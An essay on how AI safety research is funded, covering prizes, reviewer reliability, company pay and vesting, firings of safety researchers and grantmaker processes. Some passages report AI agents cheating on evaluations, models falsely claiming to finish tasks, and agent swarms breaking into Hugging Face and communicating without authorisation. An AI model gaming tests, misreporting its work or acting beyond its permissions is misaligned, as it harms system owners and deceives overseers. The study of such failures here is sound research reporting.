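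These studies probably overstate how well reviewers would judge hard-to-check safety work. Most NeurIPS papers contain experiments or proofs, which are easier to assess than conceptual arguments. Citations also measure what other researchers found useful or interesting, so if Wentworth is right that a field's standards can drift away from what matters, its reviewers could agree with each other and predict citations well without recognising progress. The studies still weaken Yudkowsky's strongest claim, because reviewers in other fields seem able to screen out clearly poor work, and that alone would help a funder a great deal.

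There is a little evidence from AI safety itself. Harms rated each application to his fund as not promising, promising or very promising, then had Claude rate 93 of them using a draft of his written method. Their ratings matched in 73 percent of cases, but Harms points out that calling every application not promising would have matched his ratings more often. In 21 percent of cases, they disagreed on whether the application was promising. After a closer look, Harms agreed with Claude in most of these.

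This is not a clean test of reliability, because Claude worked from Harms's own method and in some cases could see how he had replied to the applicant. It does show how often an expert changed his mind about his own subject when prompted to look again. Claude also tended to judge an application favorably when the applicant's code did what the application claimed. Harms was worried about a different kind of deception, in which people present a shallow understanding of the subject as a deep one, and running the code doesn't detect that.

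Harms says he often learns more from finding out who an applicant is than from the application. This may be the best a funder can do when work is hard to check, but he admits that it favours applicants who are already well known. He also compares his grants to an investment portfolio in which a few exceptional successes provide most of the value. That strategy depends on picking the very best proposals, which is what reviewers in other fields do worst.

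### Prizes

A funder who can't predict which research will succeed can wait and award prizes for work that already has. Someone still has to recognise a good result, so prizes work best where results are easy to check. Even Yudkowsky had slightly more hope for a scheme that kept such prizes separate from funding for people who might do good work later.

The $5–20 million prize for starting safety inspections between AI companies is relatively easy to judge because outsiders can confirm that one company has inspected another. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets companies ask in advance whether an inspection would qualify. It is harder to establish whether the inspectors would have noticed a serious problem.

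In early 2022, ARC ran a prize on a much harder question, eliciting latent knowledge. A model may have worked out something its operators can't see, for example that someone has tampered with their security camera. The aim is to find a training method that makes the model report this truthfully. Nobody knew how to recognise a full solution, so ARC looked for counterexamples, meaning plausible cases in which a proposed method would produce a model that gives false answers. ARC paid for proposals that got past the counterexamples it already had.

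ARC's contest received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It had offered a top prize of $50,000. Judging proposals by counterexamples worked because a counterexample is fairly easy to check once someone has thought of it. But a method that survives every known counterexample may still fail on one nobody has found, so the judges could reward progress more easily than they could have certified a solution. The contest also asked for ideas that people could write up in weeks, so it is weak evidence about whether a prize could support six years of work.

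The Corrigibility Research Fund relies more on its judge's taste. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), the fund divides at least $200,000 roughly equally between grants and retroactive prizes. Harms gives several reasons for the prizes, including that the quality of finished work is easier to see, researchers don't have to write applications, and prizes sometimes buy more effort per dollar. He awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, and hoped to give more than $60,000 in December. The grants were much more competitive. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and eight received a total of $132,000.

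Harms has no test like ARC's counterexamples. The fund accepts everything from pure theory to experiments and surveys, and he decides what is excellent. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses the fund, has to approve each payment. A single judge may reward people who share his views. Harms has tried to avoid this, and says in a comment on the announcement that he has set aside some prize money for a critic of corrigibility. He also thinks that, to a first approximation, nobody understands corrigibility, himself included. He is probably right, so it won't always be clear how good a finished piece of work is.

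The fund partly addresses the problem that prizes pay nothing until the work is done. Harms hopes that a grant will get a project started and that prizes will support it once it has results. The same work can win more than once, and he intends to reward work from earlier years if the fund continues. He can't promise that it will, so a researcher who starts a long project in the hope of a prize depends on the fund's survival as well as her own success.

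### When the problem comes with a measure

An August 2026 study shows how much easier research becomes when someone has already settled how to judge it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The work came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

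For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions against misleading scores. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

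share closed = (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

They then combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of 30 percent. If it closes none of the gap on one test, its combined score is zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

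The agents found methods that improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The models also behaved better in almost all the automated audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over, so having several different tests of the same fault was important.

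Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents would reach that point for about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, and it favours the agents, because each researcher submitted an idea without being able to test or improve it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. It still suggests that a funder can now buy very many decent automated attempts at this kind of problem for the price of a few human ones.

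The agents sometimes cheated in ways that a funder might recognise. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and more determined ones might go undetected.

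In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65 percent on the automated audit. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, which covers only the ten faults, so the scores don't show that the two versions are almost equally safe.

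Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults partly because other researchers had spent years defining and measuring them. Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title sensibly restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The agents had no score to improve for faults that nobody has noticed yet or that appear only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues also name eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of ARC's prize, as an example of research that is hard to supervise. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents beat human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, but those agents also had a score to improve.

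If agents can do much of the measurable work cheaply, funding people to improve scores on existing tests will be worth less than it used to be. Building a trustworthy test for a fault that doesn't have one will be worth more, because agents can then start working on that fault. Chen and colleagues propose tools for this, such as a system that turns a few examples of a new fault into a full evaluation. Someone would still have to judge whether the evaluation measures the right thing, and that task is as fuzzy as any in the field.

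Agents will also produce research with no score to judge it by, and Bowkis and colleagues expect its errors to be harder to find than human errors. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect, and agents built on the same model may all make the same one. Bowkis and colleagues are mostly arguing about the future, and they accept that many of today's errors are still fairly easy to catch. But they cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29 percent of cases.

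They compare the people who would oversee this research to a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. Funders already face an early version of this problem. Many of the applications that Harms received were obviously the work of AI systems, and they often listed many successful test runs but offered little insight. Checking 93 applications with Claude's help took him about 13 hours, on top of reading them all himself.

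## Safety research paid for by AI companies

A company that employs safety researchers can follow their work from week to week and redirect it at any time, while a grantmaker may see only an application and a final report. Companies can also offer things that grants rarely buy, and the most valuable is probably access to their own systems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists information that companies have and outsiders mostly lack, such as usage logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the AI systems that research depends on.

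Some topics need less of this access. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that people can improve interpretability methods without the largest models. Ines could write her proof without access to an unreleased model, though one would be more useful later, for checking whether her assumptions about training hold in practice.

### Pay and the price of freedom

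Public estimates of company pay are rough. A commenter on Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) thought that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000–900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. A year later, another commenter, in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), said that Anthropic was offering mid-level staff about $550,000. The estimates may differ because they cover different companies and years, or because the commenters valued shares differently.

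The evidence for comparing company pay with non-profit pay is even weaker. The same commenter said Open Philanthropy's fifth-best-paid employee earned about $184,000 in 2023, then withdrew the claim because the tax filing left out staff employed through a separate company. BlueDot's grants for people switching careers are capped at $200,000. University salaries are generally far below the company figures too, though a permanent post offers security that a company job doesn't. The pay gap is probably large, but these figures aren't enough to measure it.

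Part of the pay gap may reflect scientists accepting lower pay in exchange for more freedom. In a 2004 study of biologists, Scott Stern estimated this discount at roughly 20 to 30 percent of pay, which would be $60,000–90,000 on a $300,000 offer. He compared offers made to the same person. Comparing different people could hide the discount, because the most sought-after scientists can often get both higher pay and more freedom.

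Stern's percentages don't transfer easily to AI safety because his biologists were not choosing between a foundation and a company whose shares might triple in value. A safety researcher who turns down a job at such a company gives up far more than 30 percent of her pay, but much of the difference reflects how much money AI companies have. Companies also allow some freedom. Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, the company approves his public writing about his work there, and he can publish anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as he wants.

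Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up shares so he could later criticise the company. Anthropic once had secret agreements that forbade people to disparage it, but according to Carlsmith it has dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones.

### How vesting holds people in place

Suppose a company promises Ines shares worth $2.4 million over four years. The first six months' worth vests all at once at the end of the sixth month, and the rest vests monthly. If she leaves after four months, she gives up $300,000 that she would have received by staying two more. After the sixth month, each month brings her $50,000, so her financial reason to stay is strongest just before the first vesting date. If the company's value then triples, each month brings her $150,000, because the company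 promised her a number of shares rather than a sum of money. Vesting therefore gives people the strongest reason to stay at companies that are growing fast, as the leading AI companies are.

Vesting also makes it costlier to quarrel with a manager, since an employee who is dismissed usually loses her unvested shares as well.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, and not on safety. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. He also said he had not seen Anthropic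 compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do later.

His resignation shows that unvested shares don't keep everyone from leaving, but it is little evidence of how strongly they influence most people. People who stay for their shares don't usually discuss it in interviews. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Company records could show whether departures cluster just after vesting dates, as they should if this is a pattern.

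Owning shares does not always stop employees from criticizing their company publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith gave up an unusual amount of freedom when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. His job there also let him do independent writing. He moved to Anthropic to help design the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, which he calls its constitution or spec.

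Carlsmith thought working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help, and that his background suited the role especially well. He had written about AI development from a distance and wanted to find out what his own plan for solving alignment had missed. He also thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to do alignment research on the newest models, publish what they find and show the public evidence of danger. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things when they would cost it a lot of business.

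One objection to Carlsmith's new job is that most of the danger comes from models that disobey their spec, so a better spec would not help much. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. He adds that the content of a spec may affect how well developers can get a model to follow it.

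Others object that Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race. Carlsmith thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks someone can do good work at an organisation that does harm overall. Some people would rather restrain AI companies from outside, but he answers that a slowdown mostly gives safety researchers more time, and somebody still has to do the research. He has no real answer to the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's best people, and admits that he is adding to the problem.

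In an essay he wrote as he was joining Anthropic, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and writes that a wiser world would not allow any company to try. One reader said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

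Carlsmith's argument depends on whether other companies would build superintelligence anyway. He thinks nothing else could justify trying to build it now. If they would, a careful person inside one of the companies may reduce the danger. But if a company could start a general slowdown by stopping, the case for helping it continue is much weaker. Even if Carlsmith is right about his own job, his argument doesn't show that most safety researchers should work for companies, because a field in which everyone reasoned this way would have few independent critics.

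His move is also evidence about what attracts people to companies. He already had time to think and permission to write, so he apparently moved for access to the people and systems he had been writing about. He is only one person, but a foundation that wants to keep researchers like him may need to arrange access to models as well as pay them.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Scholl's essay is about employees who judge whether a new model is safe to build or release. Companies pay them largely in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so these employees could lose a great deal of money by warning that a model is unsafe. Scholl proposes paying them in cash.

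An evaluator paid an estimated $850,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares, would receive about $2.3 million in shares over four years. If she delayed a release and the company's value fell by 20 percent, she would lose about $450,000, more than half her annual pay.

The strongest objection in the comments is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it has something to lose by it. Colleagues may also listen more readily to an evaluator who is paid the same way they are. Scholl answered that a company should act on a risk estimate regardless of what the evaluator stood to lose or how loyal she seems. The commenter who raised the objection agreed but doubted that companies would do this, though he still favoured paying evaluators in cash.

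Another commenter objected to the price, estimating that replacing a thousand employees' shares would cost an extra $600 million a year. But few employees evaluate risk. At the same rate, replacing the shares of fifty evaluators would cost $30 million a year, which is tiny relative to Anthropic's revenue.

Cash paid in place of shares would have to match their value. Carlsmith worries that if safety staff earned much less than their colleagues, strong researchers who also care about money would choose to work on making models more capable instead. He decided to accept shares for now and said he might give them up later. In the same LessWrong discussion, he said he gives weight to how much he could donate, as well as to his family, his security and funding his own projects.

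An Anthropic employee in that discussion said that the value of his shares hardly affected his judgement, and that he felt more pressure from his social environment and from having a high-status job. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both points seem right. Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would remove one source of bias, but they could still fear losing their jobs or their friends' respect.

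The case for paying staff in cash rather than shares is strongest for people who can block a release. For most other staff, the share price depends very little on their own work, so shares give them little reason to change what they do from day to day. Nothing Ines proves this year is likely to move the price, and paying her in cash would do little to protect her proof from a manager who wants something more useful.

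### What company researchers study

If companies favour work that helps their products, their published research should show it. Delaney and colleagues searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for safety papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. From the preprint server, they counted only papers whose first author worked for one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts of the 80 papers and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

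| Topic | Papers | Share | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Train models on human judgments, even where people struggle to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Turn a model's internal computations into concepts people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Prevent bad behaviour on unusual inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test for dangerous abilities |
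| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Find out whether models seek power, and prevent it |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Remove dangerous abilities |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Create simple examples of misbehaviour to test safety methods on |
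| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | Use models safely even if they are misaligned |

The largest category, training on human feedback, fits the expectation that companies fund research with commercial value. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability fits less well because its commercial value is less obvious, though Delaney and colleagues suggest that it could help companies meet rules that require them to explain AI decisions. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside funding. Ines's proof would belong to safety by design, which had two papers in two and a half years.

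The count covers only published papers. A company might keep research secret because it would help competitors, or not bother to write it up, so companies may have worked on topics with no papers. The counts are also small enough that two or three more papers on model organisms would change that row considerably.

There seems to be no later count with the same categories, but the topics have clearly changed. Carlsmith mentions work at Anthropic on automating alignment research and on model welfare, neither of which has its own category in the table. OpenAI has published research on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is thinking. The study in which Anthropic's agents reduced ten known faults in language models also covered some of the rarer topics in the table, including honesty. Multi-agent safety became an urgent practical problem in July 2026, when a swarm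 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had communicated with each other without authorisation over the summer. Outside funders who use the 2024 percentages to find neglected topics could easily be wrong by now.

Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI research at five companies and six leading American universities. They examined 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and used an OpenAI model to help identify the 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. These made up about 15 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities', assuming that the study's other paper counts exclude them, as its totals imply. Across all the generative AI papers, company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers 22, with credit for each paper divided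 among its authors' institutions.

Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise after release, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical use. They blame commercial incentives, but the share among university papers was only 6 percent, so company money can't explain most of the neglect. Lack of access to data about how people use the models may explain some of it, as they also argue.

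Their complaint also differs from that of many alignment researchers. Strauss and colleagues think companies pay too much attention to models in the laboratory and too little to harms in ordinary use, while someone worried about superintelligence might want even more laboratory work. The study doesn't show which view is right. It relies mostly on titles and abstracts, some of them missing, and leaves out the reports that companies publish with new models.

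Companies also fund research at universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to identify their funders. Industry funded less than 2 percent of the papers in 2015, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than expected and cited newer work.

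This doesn't show that company money makes research better, because companies may choose researchers who would have been widely cited anyway. Company staff may also not acknowledge their employer as a funder. The data cover AI research in general and leave out NeurIPS, one of the most important conferences. For hard-to-check safety work, the most relevant finding may be the preference for recent papers, which fits the expectation that company-funded researchers choose faster-moving problems. But machine learning moves fast whoever funds it, and the study didn't measure how long anyone stayed on a problem.

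### Whether company commitments last

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Transformer describes OpenAI's promise to the team as 20 percent of its total computing, but the promise in OpenAI's announcement was 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then, over four years. OpenAI is growing quickly, and if its computing grew tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount would be only 2 percent of the new total.

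OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Some of the work may well have continued, but it became harder for outsiders to check. Nobody can easily tell how much computing power goes to safety when it is spread across a company, whereas the leaders of a single team can object if they get less than they were promised.

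Two months later OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led the team that tracked catastrophic risks, to a job focused on AI reasoning. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksander Madry* reports that OpenAI said he would still work on safety. That may be true, but the reassignment shows how easily a company can change what even a senior safety employee works on.

The same power can also benefit safety. Anthropic moved technical staff to alignment and security work in 2026, after a summer in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict. No grantmaker could redirect so many skilled people so quickly. But Anthropic can move them back, and it is too early to tell how many will stay.

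On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and had been warning colleagues for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. He believes this was why he was fired, according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

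In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, KJZZ reports. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him only that he had talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang says she heard that she was fired for opening an executive's email, which she could still access from earlier work. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

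According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear. The three had been raising concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

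Outsiders can't tell who is right without the evidence from the investigation. OpenAI has good reason to protect its designs, and disappearing messages would worry any security team. But the designs also determine how well people can monitor a model, so a researcher who wants outside advice on monitoring may need to discuss what the company most wants to keep secret. Whoever is right, the three researchers' former colleagues now know that contact with outside researchers can end in dismissal. The three, who have a stake in the dispute, say this has already made people afraid to speak.

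Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, and said its employees should share information with them, except in areas such as model architecture. OpenAI ran a pilot that placed METR and Redwood researchers inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

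## Safety research paid for by grants

OpenAI can limit what Redwood Research sees, but it can't reassign or dismiss Redwood's researchers, because grants pay for their work. Grantmakers, however, decide who can start and for how long, and later whether to fund them again.

### From application to decision

Suppose Ines wants to leave her teaching post and work on her proof full-time. Coefficient Giving's staff choose its grants, and Manifund reports that they find most of them through their own research rather than through applications. The open calls are mainly for training programmes, events and people who want to found an organisation. Under Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026, founders can ask for $200,000 to more than $200 million. These calls don't suit one mathematician with a proof, so Ines would probably do better to join an organisation that Coefficient Giving already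 supports. Staff can move fast once they like an idea, because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) takes applications from charities and companies. Ines could apply only if a charity had agreed to receive the money for her. The main round runs once a year. In 2026, applications closed on 22 April, and the fund published its recommendations on 30 September and paid after that. For a second grant, Ines would have to write a new application, and different people would probably read it. For applicants who can't wait, the fund has chosen about 40 people who can each approve "Speculation Grants" from a budget of $400,000–500,000. Most recipients get this money within a month of approval.

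Twelve part-time recommenders advised on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round through a procedure called the S-process. The fund explains that each recommender states how much good each additional sum given to an applicant would do. A program then has the recommenders take turns allocating money, each choosing the best remaining use by their own figures. The recommenders discuss the outcome and revise their figures, and the funders then decide how much of their money to distribute according to each recommender's recommendations.

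Suppose two recommenders can each give away $100,000, in steps of $50,000, to Ines or to a large laboratory. The first scores Ines's first $50,000 at 10, her second at 4, and every step for the laboratory at 7. The second scores every step for Ines at 0 and every step for the laboratory at 8. A committee that averaged these scores would value Ines's first $50,000 at 5 and the laboratory's at 7.5, so it would give her nothing. If the recommenders take turns instead, the first gives $50,000 to Ines and then $50,000 to the laboratory, and she gets a quarter of the total. This should help research that is hard to check, because Ines has to convince only one good judge, but it also helps a bad project that has one enthusiastic supporter.

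Applicants to BlueDot Impact can request up to $20,000 in about 15 minutes and get an answer in five days on average. Its Seed Grants, for new projects, pay $20,000–200,000 over six to twelve months. Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund's platform. Donors can fund it directly, as can regrantors, who each have a budget to give away as they choose. Some decisions take only days, but proposals are public, so applicants can't include confidential information.

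| Funder | Who decides | Who can apply | Time to a decision | Average grant in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff | Mostly people its staff approach; some open calls | 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases; up to three months for some open calls | About $3.2m on the public list of its main AI fund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, then funders | Charities and companies | About five months; faster for Speculation Grants | About $550,000 |
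| BlueDot Impact | Staff | Individuals and new projects | Five days to four weeks | About $7,000, not counting Seed Grants |
| Manifund | Donors and regrantors | Anyone, in public | Sometimes days | About $42,000 |

The S-process depends on recommenders having time to form a view. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the six recommenders in the 2026 main track describes being asked to look over 150–200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. The organisers had estimated 30 hours of work in total and wanted opinions on at least 50 applications. Spending the other 29 hours entirely on those 50 would allow about 35 minutes for each. The recommender thought the application form was so long that people read AI-written summaries instead, and that some colleagues had entered figures that didn't match their own views.

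A member of the fund's team replied that shorter forms would attract more careless applications, and that recommenders could divide up the detailed work. A commenter used to NIH applications found the form easy by comparison. The blogger Zvi (2025) had made a similar complaint about time in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, after spending well over the required hours in two earlier rounds and still having to rely on rules of thumb. Even so, the 2026 critic thought the fund's decisions probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

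Lightcone Commons, the newer platform, uses the same procedure with fewer demands on applicants. They answer only four questions, and individuals can apply directly (Zvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). The organisers expected recommendations for the first round around 23 October 2026 but had published no results by 1 November. They want to run a round every month, which would help researchers more than the shorter form does.

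### What renewals cost

A slow decision matters more when a researcher has to wait for one every year. Suppose Ines applies for her next grant five months before the current one ends. She spends one month on applications and reports for each renewal, and the new money arrives two months after the old money runs out. Over the six years she expects to need, her time would divide as follows.

| | One-year grants | Three-year grants |
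|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 5 | 1 |
| Months spent on applications and reports | 5 | 1 |
| Months without pay | 10 | 2 |
| Months left for funded work on the proof | 57 | 69 |

The researcher loses twelve more months of work with one-year grants than with three-year grants. She could use savings to work through the gaps, as many researchers probably do, but she would then be partly funding herself. If every decision took 12 days and every form 45 minutes, as with BlueDot's career grants, almost all of the difference would disappear.

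Ines's other problem, which speed would not solve, is that she will have nothing to publish for three years. On one-year grants, she first has to apply for renewal after seven months. Six years of funding would take five renewals on one-year grants but only one on three-year grants. If each renewal independently has an 80 percent chance, she has about a one in three chance of getting all five, compared with 80 percent for the single renewal. The real difference is probably smaller, because a funder who has already renewed a grant twice is likely to do so again. Even three years is slightly too short for her, because she would have to apply for renewal after 31 months, five months before she expects her first publishable result.

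The known three-year grants in AI safety went to organisations, including Coefficient Giving's grants to BlueDot and Epoch AI. Individuals usually get a year or less, so Ines's best chance of a long grant is to work for an organisation that has one, though she would then have a manager again.

### Who gets the grants

Grants are easiest to get for people changing career. BlueDot has made about 1,250 grants since it began giving on a large scale in 2026, and in September it took over Coefficient Giving's programme for career changers. Most of these grants are far too small to pay for a year's work, but they may cover a course, a trip or a first experiment, which helps people find out whether they like the work.

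Independent researchers who have already made the switch face more competition. One funding round hosted by Manifund received 581 applications for a total of $1 million and funded 33, at about $30,000 each. ILIAD, a programme for foundational alignment research, accepts people outside universities and would suit Ines's subject well, but it doesn't publish the size of its grants.

Some calls for proposals are aimed at professors. Schmidt Sciences and several partners offered up to $1 million over one or two years for research on how AI systems interact. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the British Alignment Project has chosen its first 60 projects. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on two other calls by summer 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November. A professor with a permanent salary can wait through such a delay, but an independent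 researcher may have to take another job.

Existing organisations receive much larger sums, sometimes from several funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. FAR.AI expects that having several funders will let it offer long-term jobs and cope if one changes its mind.

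### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund used to pay many people who didn't fit these categories. According to EA Funds, the organisation that ran it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000, enough to pay someone for five months at $100,000 a year.

Near the end of 2024, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund explained to donors which gaps the fund filled. Most large funders made no grants below a few hundred thousand dollars, and many accepted applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record. The fund accepted applications all year from people with no institution behind them. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical round of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, applied to the fund. The manager also wanted some technical researchers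 to work outside AI companies, because people who hope to work at a company may hesitate to criticise it.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the outgoing managers explains that many other funders had entered the field and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Legal problems also played a part. The manager was often most excited about grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to politics, but these took a lot of time and carried most of the legal risk for the charity that housed the fund. Over time, this affected which grants the manager was willing to consider. The fund had already shrunk from 100–200 grants a year until 2024 to 20 in 2025, so most of the loss to applicants came before the closure.

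EA Funds has replaced its earlier fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which also makes small grants to new projects. The people behind the two funds disagree about who should choose grants. The outgoing manager thinks full-time grantmakers rarely understand a subject deeply, since they spend little time doing research or running organisations. The old fund therefore relied on people who did such work and made grants on the side. EA Funds has hired a full-time head for the new fund because it wants to give applicants quick, reliable answers. It worries that applicants who wait too long will choose a PhD or a safer job instead.

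Both are probably right about different researchers. A career changer with rent to pay needs an answer soon, and a mistake about a $20,000 grant costs little. Ines needs someone who can judge an unfinished proof, and an expert's answer after two months would help her more than a quick refusal from someone who can't follow it. The new fund had published none of its grants by November, so there is no evidence yet of whether it can provide both fast decisions and expert review.

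### Large grants for long work

Three grants in 2026 were big enough to support many researchers like Ines. The largest was $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution wants to combine theory with careful experiments and have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. It intends to pay well above what non-profits and universities usually pay, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer.

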